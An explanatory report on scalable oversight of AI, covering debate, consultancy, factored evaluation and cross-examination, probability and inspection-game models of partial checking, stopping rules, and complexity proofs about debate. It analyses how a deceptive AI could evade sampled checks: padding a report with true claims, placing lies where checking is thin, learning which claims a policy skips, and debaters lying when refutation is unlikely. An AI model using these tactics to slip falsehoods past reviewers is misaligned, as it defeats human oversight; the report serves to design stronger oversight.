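# Refutation budgets in debate and factored oversight of AI systems

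## What a refutation budget is and how debate and factored evaluation spend it

A refutation budget is the total scrutiny available for challenging the claims in an AI system's answer. The idea is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on how people or weaker AI systems can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Every overseer eventually runs out of time or reaches material that is too hard to check, and false claims beyond that point go unchallenged.

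Suppose an AI system writes a report concluding that a closed road bridge can safely reopen. The report makes forty factual claims, on matters such as steel thickness, traffic loads and inspection dates, and two are false. The engineer who must approve it has time to check five. If the engineer picks five at random, they will miss both false claims about three times in four. Researchers have proposed several protocols, meaning rules for who argues, who checks and who decides, intended to make better use of those five checks.

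### The protocols

In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a weaker judge, who may be a person or a smaller model, and each system tries to win. One system defends the bridge report and the other attacks it. The attacker has read all forty claims, and a competent one will skip the thirty-eight true claims and challenge a false one, such as the steel thickness. The two systems argue back and forth until the dispute narrows to something the engineer can settle alone, such as the reading in a gauge log for one girder. The attacker has a reason to find the weakest claim, and its choice determines where the engineer looks.

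In consultancy, a single adviser, who may be dishonest, argues to the judge with no attacker to oppose them. The engineer in effect interviews the report's author and has to think of the hard questions without help. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this set-up as a comparison for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards answers that merely sound true. Consultancy is still a standard comparison, for instance in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

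Consultancy may not be a fair comparison for debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that requiring an adviser to defend a false answer can make consultancy look artificially weak. Their "open" version lets the adviser defend whatever answer it came up with. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a different refinement, double consultancy, in which the judge reads advocates for both answers but neither advocate has seen the other's case. Any advantage that debate has over double consultancy should therefore come from refutation rather than from hearing two sides.

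Factored evaluation divides the checking among many people. It starts from a claim tree, in which a main claim (the bridge can reopen) rests on subclaims (the girders still carry their design load, traffic will stay under the limit), and these rest on further subclaims or on evidence such as gauge readings. Every step must be checked, but each evaluator sees only one, so nobody has to understand the whole bridge report. One evaluator gets a subclaim with its readings and estimates how likely the subclaim is to be true. Another gets the main claim with its subclaims, assumes the subclaims are true, and estimates whether the conclusion follows. Ought (2020), a research organisation that tried the method on claims about film reviews, combined these estimates by a weakest-link rule, under which one step that looks invalid is enough to reject the main claim.

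At the other extreme, cross-examination has the judge check only one step. One debater writes out a whole computation or argument, and the other points to one alleged error for the judge to check. The defender of the bridge report might write out a load calculation thousands of lines long. The challenger names one line, and the engineer checks whether it follows from the lines it draws on. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which a challenger who points to a sound intermediate step loses. The engineer does very little of the work, but only because the challenger has already found the bad line.

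### Where they come from

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), starting from the limits of human supervision. People can demonstrate some behaviours but can only recognise others, such as a robot's backflip. Harder answers may contain flaws too subtle for a person to notice unaided, and an objection to such an answer may itself be flawed. Debate allows further objections until the judge has enough to decide. The paper compares this to Go, where a novice cannot tell whether an expert's move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game from there and count the score.

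A debate can stay short because it follows one path through the tree of possible arguments, and a debater who drops a point to start a new one concedes the dropped point. Debate relies on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues regard this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They also proved that, with idealised debaters, debate lets a judge settle far harder questions than the judge could check alone.

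Factored cognition, the broader idea behind factored evaluation, is the attempt to break intellectual work into pieces small enough to check or automate one by one. It is closely tied to iterated amplification, a training proposal also from 2018, in which a person splits a question into subquestions, AI assistants answer them, and the person combines the answers. According to a reader's comment on the online essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, amplification needs a person who can find the right way to split the question, while debate assumes only that a good breakdown exists and that a human could verify each step once shown it. But debate needs AI systems strong enough to find that breakdown. It therefore moves effort from the judge to the debaters, so a budget is hard to interpret without knowing whose effort it limits.

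### Whose effort the budget limits

The phrase "refutation budget" does not seem to occur in the research literature. This report uses it to cover limits that go by other names. The closest match is probably in *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents in misleading environments. It analyses an agent that has encountered a false claim and has a fixed number of searches left to find the refutation. Other researchers refer to a question budget, a word limit, a number of rounds or a number of queries. Most of these limit either the judge or the challenger.

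The judge's budget is how much the judge may read, ask or check before deciding. It is often measured in questions. In the experiment *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the judge had not read the text under dispute and could ask 0, 1, 2, 5 or 20 yes-or-no questions of a model that had. Theorists count oracle queries, which are requests for a trusted answer to a small question. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), each query represents asking for human judgment on one question, and a good protocol needs few of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a finer unit, the number of bits the judge reads, and set no limit on the length of the debaters' transcript.

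Some judges can buy more scrutiny. In the experiments of Michael and colleagues the judge chose when to stop, and received the score

log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. An extra round therefore pays for itself if it lifts that probability from 80% to about 83%. This is a price on scrutiny, with no fixed ceiling.

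The challenger's budget is how much searching, computing or speaking the party looking for errors may do. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, capped each critique or rebuttal at 50, 100 or 150 words and deducted points for exceeding the cap. Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, so one round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Computation is harder to observe, because a model may reason at length before it writes a short critique. Kenton and colleagues discuss concurrent work by Wells and others that instead limited the model's hidden reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of words).

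Two further units, rounds and tree depth, are less clear-cut because they add to both the arguing and the judging. An extra round gives each debater another speech and the judge more to read. Tree depth is the number of layers in a claim tree. In Ought's scheme, a depth-0 tree is the bare claim, depth 1 adds quotations for and against it, and depth 2 puts a layer of subclaims between the claim and the quotations. A deeper tree means more work for the experts who build and rebut it and more steps to judge, though each step should be simpler.

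Keeping the two budgets apart clears up some apparent contradictions. Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better with a tight word limit on the challenger, who otherwise wrote at great length and won almost every time. In *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, judges did worse with one or two questions than with none. This second limit applied to the judge rather than the challenger, so neither finding bears directly on the other. Theoretical work tends to separate the two budgets more clearly. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) gives the debaters computing time polynomial in the size of the problem, and separately limits the judge to a sub-linear number of oracle queries.

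### Size and division

Two overseers with equal budgets can spend them very differently. The engineer could check each of five claims once, as in factored evaluation, or follow a single claim five levels down to the raw measurements, as in cross-examination. Some systems decide how to spend the budget as they go. In *CLAIR-Fin* (2026), a system for answering questions about financial documents, one AI agent attacks a drafted claim and rates each attack as low, medium or high in severity. Only a high rating triggers a rebuttal, and no claim gets more than two, so an easy claim uses very little of the budget.

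A small experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests that the choice of target can matter more than the size of the budget. The judge was an image classifier given only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 48.2% of the time from four random pixels and 59.4% from six. When two opposed programs, one honest and one arguing for a false digit, took turns choosing the pixels, accuracy with four pixels rose to 85.2%. Most of that gain depended on requiring the dishonest program to name its false digit at the start and stick to it. Without that rule, accuracy with four pixels was 59.7%.

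A refutation budget can also be useful when a debater doesn't spend it. Irving and colleagues built a companion game for human players in which two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. A debater can also state a pixel's colour without revealing it. If the statement is a lie, the opponent can reveal that pixel to expose it, so leaving the statement unchallenged amounts to admitting it is true.

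### Two kinds of error

A judge can err by accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Ought and Elasky et al. call accepting a false claim a "false positive", which may confuse readers used to medical tests, where "positive" means the test found a problem.

More challenges catch more lies, but they also give the judge more chances to reject true claims. Say the engineer upholds 90% of challenges to false claims and, by mistake, 10% of challenges to true ones. The average results for the bridge report would then be as follows.

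| Claims challenged | False claims caught (of 2) | True claims rejected (of 38) |
|---|---|---|
| 5, at random | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20, at random | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| All 40 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 5, including both false ones | 1.8 | 0.3 |

This engineer is fairly accurate, but true claims so outnumber false ones that he or she strikes out about two true claims for every lie caught. A larger budget raises both numbers proportionally, while choosing better which claims to check changes the ratio. Wrongly striking out a true claim does much more damage under a weakest-link rule, which rejects the whole report if any claim is struck out. If all forty claims were true and the engineer's mistakes were independent, the report would survive a full check only 1.5% of the time.

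How much it matters to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one depends on how the verdict is used. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. Ought also prioritized avoiding false acceptances. But a judge could avoid them entirely by rejecting every answer, which would make its verdicts useless. For that reason, Kenton and colleagues score their judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts right and wrong verdicts on both true and false answers. This is especially important in their setup because the critic's reward is the share of judge votes against a solution, so the critic benefits even when the rejected solution is correct. In debates between one true answer and one false one, believing the false answer means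 rejecting the true one, so a single accuracy figure covers both errors.

Confirming each alleged error before acting on it can ease the trade-off between rejecting correct solutions and accepting flawed ones, although the confirmation also uses some of the refutation budget. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) splits the work between a proposer, which searches widely for possible errors, and a validator, which checks whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. On a benchmark called FirstProof-Eval, the same model was much better at telling good from bad when it judged one alleged error at a time than when it judged a whole solution, scoring 0.90 instead of 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

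## Probability models of checking only some of the claims

If the engineer checks five of the bridge report's forty claims at random and finds that all five are true, the engineer has some reason to trust the other thirty-five. Simple probability models can measure how strong that reason is. In these models, the budget is the number of claims the judge can check.

### Random checks

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, model a document with *n* claims, of which a reviewer checks *b*, chosen at random without repeats. A reliable document contains no false claims and a flawed one contains *f* of them. The document passes if the reviewer finds nothing false, so a flawed document passes only when every check happens to land on one of its *n* − *f* true claims. Writing C(*n*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *n*, the chance of that is

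*q* = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*).

For the bridge report, with *n* = 40, *f* = 2 and *b* = 5, this is (35 × 34) / (40 × 39), or about 0.76.

The engineer doesn't know which kind of report this is, and cares less about *q* than about how far to trust a report that has passed. Bańka and Chudziak call this the Predictive Value of Pass: the probability that a document is reliable, given that it passed. If *p* is the probability of a reliable document before any checking, Bayes' rule gives

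Predictive Value of Pass = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If half of a thousand such reports are reliable, all 500 reliable ones pass, and so do about 381 of the 500 flawed ones. Of the 881 that pass, 57% are reliable, so five clean checks raise the engineer's confidence from 50% to 57%. An engineer who started at 90% would move only to 92%.

Whether 57% is enough depends on the stakes. If approving a reliable report has benefit *V* and approving a flawed one does harm *L*, approval does at least as much good as harm on average only when the Predictive Value of Pass is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*). At 57%, this requires *L* to be at most 1.3 times *V*, and reopening an unsafe bridge presumably does far more harm than that.

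The engineer needs 31 checks to bring a flawed report's chance of passing below 5% (30 leave it at 5.8%, and 31 at 4.6%). That is more than three quarters of the report, so for a document of this size it is not many fewer checks than checking everything.

### Padding with true claims

The table applies the same formula to documents of increasing length with a fixed budget. It assumes two false claims and a starting probability of 0.5.

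| Claims in the document | Chance that a flawed document passes five checks | Predictive Value of Pass after five checks | Checks needed for a value of 0.8 | Checks needed for a value of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 5 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 10 | 13 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 20 | 27 |
| 80 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 40 | 53 |

An AI system can therefore make two lies more likely to get through by adding harmless true claims, without changing the lies themselves. Adding thirty true claims to a ten-claim document raises its chance of passing from 22% to 76%. Bańka and Chudziak call this true-claim padding, and they prove that for a fixed budget and a fixed number of false claims, a longer document never makes a pass more informative.

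They also ran the process on FEVEROUS, a public benchmark of labelled factual claims with supporting text and tables. For each setting they assembled 1,000 reliable and 1,000 flawed documents from the claims and simulated 20 random audits of each. With two false claims per flawed document and five checks, the share of flawed documents passing the audit rose from 0.220 to 0.880 as documents grew from 10 claims to 80, and the Predictive Value of Pass fell from 0.820 to 0.532. With five false claims, it fell from 0.997 to 0.581. In 80-claim documents with five false claims, increasing the budget from 3 checks to 10 raised the value only from 0.550 to 0.667. The results were almost identical on FEVER, a similar benchmark that uses only text.

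This agreement mostly confirms the arithmetic. The simulated reviewer read off the correct labels, so neither the wording of a claim nor the difficulty of checking it could affect the outcome. As Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge, the experiment does not show how well real reviewers would do on real AI-written documents.

Padding works only if the number of false claims stays small as the document grows. When Bańka and Chudziak made a fifth of the claims in every document false, the Predictive Value of Pass fell only from 0.819 to 0.761 over the same range of lengths. Random checking is good at spotting sloppy documents but often misses one or two errors planted in a careful document, which is the case that matters most if the author is deceptive.

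Bańka and Chudziak suggest either increasing the number of checks with the number of claims or limiting the length of the output. For a fixed level of assurance, the number of checks required grows roughly in proportion to the document's length. Their rule of thumb is *b* ≈ (*n*/*f*) log(1/*q*₀), where *q*₀ is the tolerable chance of passing a flawed document. The rule holds only when checks cover a small part of a long document, so it doesn't suit the bridge report, where *q*₀ = 0.05 gives 60 checks for only 40 claims.

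The model also assumes that checks are always correct. The engineer in the earlier example misjudged 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If that engineer did the checking, a reliable report would survive five checks 59% of the time and a flawed one 47% of the time. The Predictive Value of Pass would hardly change, at 0.56, but the engineer would reject about four in ten reliable reports. Errors in real documents may also cluster, so that the truth of one claim is evidence about related claims. The model does not use this evidence.

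The assumption that all claims matter equally is the one most at odds with deception. A false date for the last repainting and a false figure for steel thickness each count as one error, and a reviewer who samples uniformly spends as much effort on one as on the other.

### A deceiver who chooses where to lie

Uniform sampling has one advantage against a deceiver, which is that every claim is equally likely to be checked. But a deceiver gains more from some lies than from others, and will choose the more valuable ones.

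Game theorists have studied this problem since the 1960s, when arms control analysts asked how an inspector with limited resources should verify that a state was complying with a treaty. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting field, which also covers auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. An inspection game has an inspector, who cannot check everything, and an inspectee, who may try to break the rules where the inspector is not looking. Here the inspector is the reviewer and the inspectee is the AI system that wrote the document.

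In a simple model, the deceiver tells one lie, a check always exposes a lie, and an exposed lie gains nothing. Let *v*ᵢ be the deceiver's gain from an undetected lie on claim *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be the probability that the reviewer checks that claim. The expected gain from lying on claim *i* is then *v*ᵢ(1 − *c*ᵢ). A deceiver who knows the probabilities will choose the claim with the largest expected gain, so the reviewer should choose probabilities that make this largest gain as small as possible.

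If one claim is more tempting than all the others, the reviewer can always do better by moving some checking to it. This stops working only when every claim that gets any checking is equally tempting, at some common level *t*. A claim worth less than *t* needs no checks, because lying about it is unattractive even when nobody looks. So

*c*ᵢ = 1 − *t*/*v*ᵢ if *v*ᵢ is greater than *t*, and *c*ᵢ = 0 otherwise,

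with *t* set so that the probabilities add up to the number of checks available.

Suppose four claims are worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 to the deceiver, and the reviewer can check only one. If the reviewer only ever checks the first two, then (1 − *t*/10) + (1 − *t*/5) = 1, which gives *t* = 3.33. The reviewer should check the first claim with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The other two are worth less than 3.33, so the reviewer is right not to check them. The table compares this strategy with some obvious alternatives. In its last column, the deceiver can tell several lies instead of one, but loses the whole gain if the reviewer finds any of them.

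| How the reviewer uses one check | Chances of checking the claims worth 10, 5, 2 and 1 | Deceiver's best expected gain from one lie | Best expected gain if several lies are allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| Always the most valuable claim | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| In proportion to value | 0.56, 0.28, 0.11, 0.06 | 4.44 | 4.44 |
| Equalising the best lies | 0.67, 0.33, 0, 0 | 3.33 | 5.33 |

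Against a single lie, one well-placed check works better than two uniform ones, which would leave the deceiver an expected gain of 5. Always checking the most valuable claim works badly because the deceiver can predict it and lie about the claim worth 5 instead.

The last column shows the risk of taking the equalising rule too literally. Under that rule, a deceiver who can tell several lies can lie on the claims worth 5, 2 and 1 and escape detection two thirds of the time. Checking in proportion to value is then the best use of one check, since no other set of probabilities keeps the deceiver's expected gain below 4.44. Which rule is right depends on how many lies the reviewer expects and what happens to the rest of the document when one is found.

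*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) solves a more general version, motivated by hospitals that audit employees' access to patient records. The auditor can inspect one of *n* targets, the employee picks one to violate, and the harm to the hospital need not equal the gain to the employee. The solution has the same form, in that every target that might be audited is exactly as tempting to the employee as the one they attack. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspectors, each able to audit only certain targets, for example because a human auditor lacks expertise in the others. That restriction seems likely to matter for AI oversight too, because the most valuable claims may also be the ones that few reviewers can judge.

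In both models the auditor commits to the probabilities in advance and the adversary learns them. Blocki and colleagues defend this on the security principle that a mechanism should work even when everyone knows how it works. The assumption also makes sense for an AI system, since a model trained repeatedly against the same checking policy could learn which claims the policy tends to skip. However, the adversary must not be able to predict which claims will actually be drawn for checking.

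Stake-weighted checking requires an estimate of the stakes, and a deceiver benefits from making an important claim look minor. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, notes that inspectors who divide their effort across categories should put the most effort where violations are most profitable, and that violations will concentrate there as well. Repeatedly finding lies among the heavily checked claims is therefore no reason to conclude that the lightly checked ones need more attention.

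McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, relax the remaining assumptions by allowing for inspections that can miss things and players who are unsure of each other's resources. Their model is closer to the situation of a reviewer who doesn't know how many lies to expect. All of these models treat claims as a flat list. Proofs about debate deal with claims that support one another in a tree, where a lie can be several layers below the conclusion that depends on it.

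### Penalties in place of checks

So far, a deceiver whose lie is exposed has lost only the gain it hoped for. If exposure also carries a penalty, fewer checks are enough to deter lying.

Avenhaus gives the example of ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between buying a ticket and risking the fine when the fine multiplied by the chance of inspection equals the fare, so the right inspection rate is the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, checking one passenger in twenty is enough, and doubling the fine halves the number of checks needed. Avenhaus reports that the actual figures for Munich roughly fitted this rule. Even so, the city treasurer had complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One likely reason is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before the inspectors got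 to them.

For claims in a document, let *F* be the penalty for an exposed lie. Lying on a claim worth *v* has an expected value of *v*(1 − *c*) − *Fc*, which falls to zero when

*c* = *v* / (*v* + *F*).

In the illustration with claims worth 10, 5, 2 and 1, deterring every lie without a penalty requires checking all four claims. With a penalty of about 11.5, one check per document is enough, with the claims checked with probabilities of roughly 0.47, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.08. With a penalty of 100, one check for every six documents is enough. Every claim now needs some chance of being checked, even the least valuable, because the aim is to make every lie unprofitable and not just to limit the damage from the best lie.

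Taken to its limit, this reasoning suggests enormous penalties and almost no checking. Davidson, Martin and Wilson (2012) attribute to the economist Gary Becker's work on crime the idea that very high fines let an enforcer cut back on costly inspections. One reason to stop well short of that limit is that heavy fines can make a workplace fearful and less productive, so Blocki and colleagues include the harm from punishment in their model. Another reason, from Avenhaus, is that an inspector who wants to miss fewer violations must accept more false alarms, and an inspector who allows no false alarms will leave some violations unpunished. In a version where the inspector announces the false-alarm rate beforehand, the best choice is the lowest rate that still makes the inspectee willing to comply.

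Judges sometimes uphold bad objections, so a model facing large penalties for refuted claims may learn to avoid claims that someone could attack, even true and useful ones.

Abram Demski added a penalty to the rules of debate in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each turn, the judge decides whether the new argument defeats the previous one, assuming that nothing will later defeat the new argument. A player who defeats the previous argument gains 1 point, and the player whose argument is defeated loses 2. A player who concedes or says something unconvincing scores 0 for that turn.

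In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they have found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that a future flat may not allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office instead. The first system now has −2 points and the second has +1. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, so it gains 1 point and the second loses 2. The second concedes, and both finish on −1. Each successful refutation lowers the combined score by 1, so the game is not zero-sum.

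Under these payoffs, a player with no honest reply left can concede and score 0, or give a false reply that convinces the judge for the moment. The false reply earns 1 point immediately and loses 2 if the opponent refutes it. If the probability of refutation is *r*, the expected score is 1 − 2*r*, so lying scores better on average than conceding only when *r* is below one half. If the loss were only 1 point, the expected score would be 1 − *r*, and lying would score better on average whenever there was any chance that the opponent would fail to refute it. Demski chose the 2-point penalty for this reason.

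The debate might also end before the opponent can answer. If this happens with probability *e*, an opponent who would otherwise refute the lie with probability *s* does so with probability (1 − *e*)*s*. When *e* is 20%, *s* has to be above 62.5% to deter the lie. When *e* is 50% or more, even an opponent who would always refute the lie, given the chance, cannot make its expected payoff negative. A tight limit on rounds can therefore undo the effect of the penalty.

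The same penalty also applies to honest objectors. A player who correctly refutes a lie earns 1 point but risks 2 if the opponent convinces the judge with a false reply, so the objection is worth making only if the chance of being wrongly refuted is below one half. Raising the penalty to 4 points would deter lies that the opponent refutes only a quarter of the time, but it would also deter honest objections that face a one-in-four risk of being wrongly refuted. In this game, a larger penalty is therefore not a simple substitute for a better judge.

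A commenter on the essay objected that the first player would lie and the second would concede for fear of the reply. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. The commenter also argued that if every argument, true or false, has some convincing answer, no scoring rule can single out honesty. In a later edit, Demski acknowledged that the essay gives little reason to prefer this scoring to the usual zero-sum kind. The threshold still shows that any such penalty depends on the challenger having enough budget to refute lies more often than liars can refute the truth.

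### Stopping when satisfied

The calculations for random checks assume that the reviewer decides on the number of checks beforehand and sticks to it. In practice, people usually check until they feel satisfied, so they stop early if the first results look good.

Stopping early when the results look good can invalidate a guarantee about how often flawed documents are accepted. Suppose each check of a flawed document independently comes out clean half the time. A reviewer who always makes ten checks, and accepts if at least eight are clean, will accept a flawed document 5.5% of the time. If the reviewer can also accept after five checks when at least four are clean, the standard is still 80%, but the chance of accepting a flawed document rises to almost 20%, because the document has two chances to pass and the first is based on only five checks.

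*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the reviewer stops. The reviewer questions a language model about a claim, and each question may depend on the earlier answers. The evidence starts at 1. Before each check, the reviewer needs an upper bound *q* on the probability that a false claim would pass it. If the claim passes, the reviewer multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*, so passing a stricter check adds more evidence. If it fails, the reviewer rejects the claim. The reviewer accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/*δ* (20 for a 5% risk), where *δ* is the tolerable probability of accepting a false claim.

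This works for much the same reason that a gambler cannot beat a fair game by choosing when to leave. If the claim is false, it passes with probability at most *q*, and passing multiplies the evidence by 1/*q*, so the evidence cannot grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound covers the entire review, whenever the reviewer stops and however cleverly the model adapts its answers.

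In the bridge report, suppose again that a flawed version contains at least two false claims and that the engineer's checks are perfect. After five random checks without repeats, the evidence is 1.3. It reaches 4.1 after twenty checks and 17.3 after thirty, and passes 20 on the thirty-first. The e-process therefore takes the same 31 checks as before, but an engineer who feels satisfied after ten can now see that the evidence is only 1.8, far below the 20 required.

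The more practical gain is that the reviewer can follow up on suspicions. Questions prompted by the conversation normally carry no guarantee, since the model's answers may have steered the reviewer towards harmless material. Zhang and colleagues therefore mix these questions with random checks at a rate fixed before each round, and count only the random checks towards the bound. In their running example, a conference organiser checks a schedule for clashes against a full list of requirements. If the list has 40 requirements and the organiser draws one at random each round, with repeats allowed, reducing the risk to 5% takes 119 clean checks. If the organiser spends half the rounds, on average, on hunches, it takes 239 rounds. The hunches may well find a clash sooner, but they don't strengthen the guarantee if they find none.

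Human mistakes further weaken the evidence from each pass. If the reviewer carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, the bound *q* becomes 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). Long reviews also make true claims more likely to be rejected, because a reviewer who gets each check right 99% of the time has only a 73% chance of completing 31 checks without a mistake. There may or may not be a range of review lengths that keeps both false acceptances and false rejections low enough. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, with strong checks and a reviewer who tires slightly each round, any length from 2 to 11 checks meets the targets of at most 10% false acceptances and 20% false rejections.

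Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of verifying the product of two large matrices with the same total effort. Multiplying the matrices again by hand is an exact check, but under their assumptions the person makes a mistake about 6% of the time, which misses a 5% target for false acceptance. Five rounds of a quick randomised test, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time, lower the bound on false acceptance to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The result depends on an assumed figure for how mentally taxing the full multiplication is. If that figure is halved, the single exact check also meets the target.

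These guarantees depend on the accuracy of the bounds they use. For a schedule, the bound follows from drawing at random from a complete list, but an open-ended argument may have no such list, and nobody may know how often a false claim would survive a given question. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, with a second language model as the reviewer. Answers that the reviewing model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. No people took part, so the human error rates that the theory needs are still unmeasured.

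## Proofs about debates in which the challenger can find the error

The engineer needs 31 random checks to be fairly sure of exposing a flawed bridge report. One check is enough if an honest challenger knows where the false claims are and points to one. Proofs about debate extend this advantage from lists of claims to long computations, in which every step depends on earlier ones.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose the defender claims that there are 82,026 primes below 2²⁰ (about a million), when there are actually 82,025. The defender must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to 82,026. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and the challenger names a wrong one. The defender then splits that half in the same way, and so on. After twenty splits, the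 dispute is about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge does twenty additions and one primality test, whereas a direct count would take about a million tests. The method fails if the challenger can't tell which half is wrong.

### What long debates can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Polynomial means that the memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is an example. A computer can explore one line of play at a time and reuse the same memory for the next, but the number of lines is enormous.

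Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a debate with polynomially many turns and a polynomial-time judge in which the best play leads to the right answer. The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which two players take turns making statements, and the answer is yes exactly when the first player can get the judge to say yes however the second player replies.

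A fixed limit on the number of turns probably restricts which questions a debate can settle, even with perfect debaters. A judge working alone can settle only problems that are easy to solve. With one statement from one AI system, the judge can also settle problems whose answers are easy to check. Each further turn moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of nested classes of problems. The debate covers all of PSPACE only if the number of turns can grow with the size of the question.

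The theorem applies to debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

Complexity theorists have known since 1992 that a single untrusted prover, with no opposing debater, can convince a polynomial-time judge of any true answer in PSPACE. However, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this result requires an exact mathematical description of the computation. It doesn't hold when the computation consults an oracle, such as human judgment, whose inner workings nobody can write down. If the conclusion depends on a thousand human judgments all being right, a judge facing a single prover may have to check every one. The debate theorem still holds with an oracle, because the challenger can point to the judgment that is wrong.

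Chen and colleagues would still like to do without the challenger, because they doubt that two AI systems will be equally able and that one will be truthful. They show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. In their most efficient protocol, the number of oracle queries grows in proportion to 1/*ε*. Spot checks therefore work well if the conclusion can tolerate some errors, so a challenger is most valuable when a single false step can overturn it.

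### How little the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no question as the smallest number of bits the judge must read for the honest debater to be able to win whatever the other debater does. The count includes bits read from both the question's input and the debate transcript.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if a circuit of *s* two-input logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. The proof uses cross-examination, which goes as follows for a circuit of 2²⁰ gates whose output the defender says is 0.

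1. The defender writes down the value of every gate, which takes 1,048,576 bits.
2. The challenger writes down the address of one gate that is supposedly wrong. With 2²⁰ gates, an address is 20 bits long.
3. The judge reads the address (20 bits), the defender's value for that gate (1 bit) and the values of the gate's two inputs (2 bits).
4. The judge, who knows the layout of the circuit, checks whether the gate's value follows from its inputs. The challenger wins if it does not, or if the challenger pointed to the output gate and the defender's value there is 1. Otherwise the defender wins.

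The judge has read 23 bits. If the true output is 0, an honest defender writes the correct value at every gate, and the challenger has no error to find. If the true output is 1, a defender who writes 1 at the output gate concedes. A defender who writes 0 there must have written a value for at least one gate that doesn't follow from that gate's inputs, because if every gate were right, the circuit would output 1. The defender can't hide the error by misstating the question, because the lowest gates take their inputs from the question itself, which the judge can read directly.

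Doubling the size of the computation adds only one bit, so a circuit of about a trillion gates needs 43 bits. The check itself takes three bits whatever the circuit's size, and the other 40 are used to learn where to look.

No protocol can do much better. Suppose the question is whether all 2²⁰ entries in a list are 1. A challenger who says no can give the address of a 0 in 20 bits, and the judge then reads that entry, for a total of 21. A judge who reads only 20 bits, choosing each position based on the bits already read, can reach at most 2²⁰ − 1 different positions across all possible debates, so at least one entry can never affect the verdict. By the same argument, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits for any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of its input. Letting the judge choose positions at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by at most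 3 bits.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is that debate with a budget proportional to log *n* can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a helper string of polynomial length that may depend on the length of the input but not on its content. To settle a problem within this budget, the two systems first hold a debate of the 2018 kind. The defender then writes out the judge's calculation of the verdict, gate by gate, and the challenger points to one error in it. If that calculation has *n*² gates, the judge reads 2 log₂(*n*) + 3 bits.

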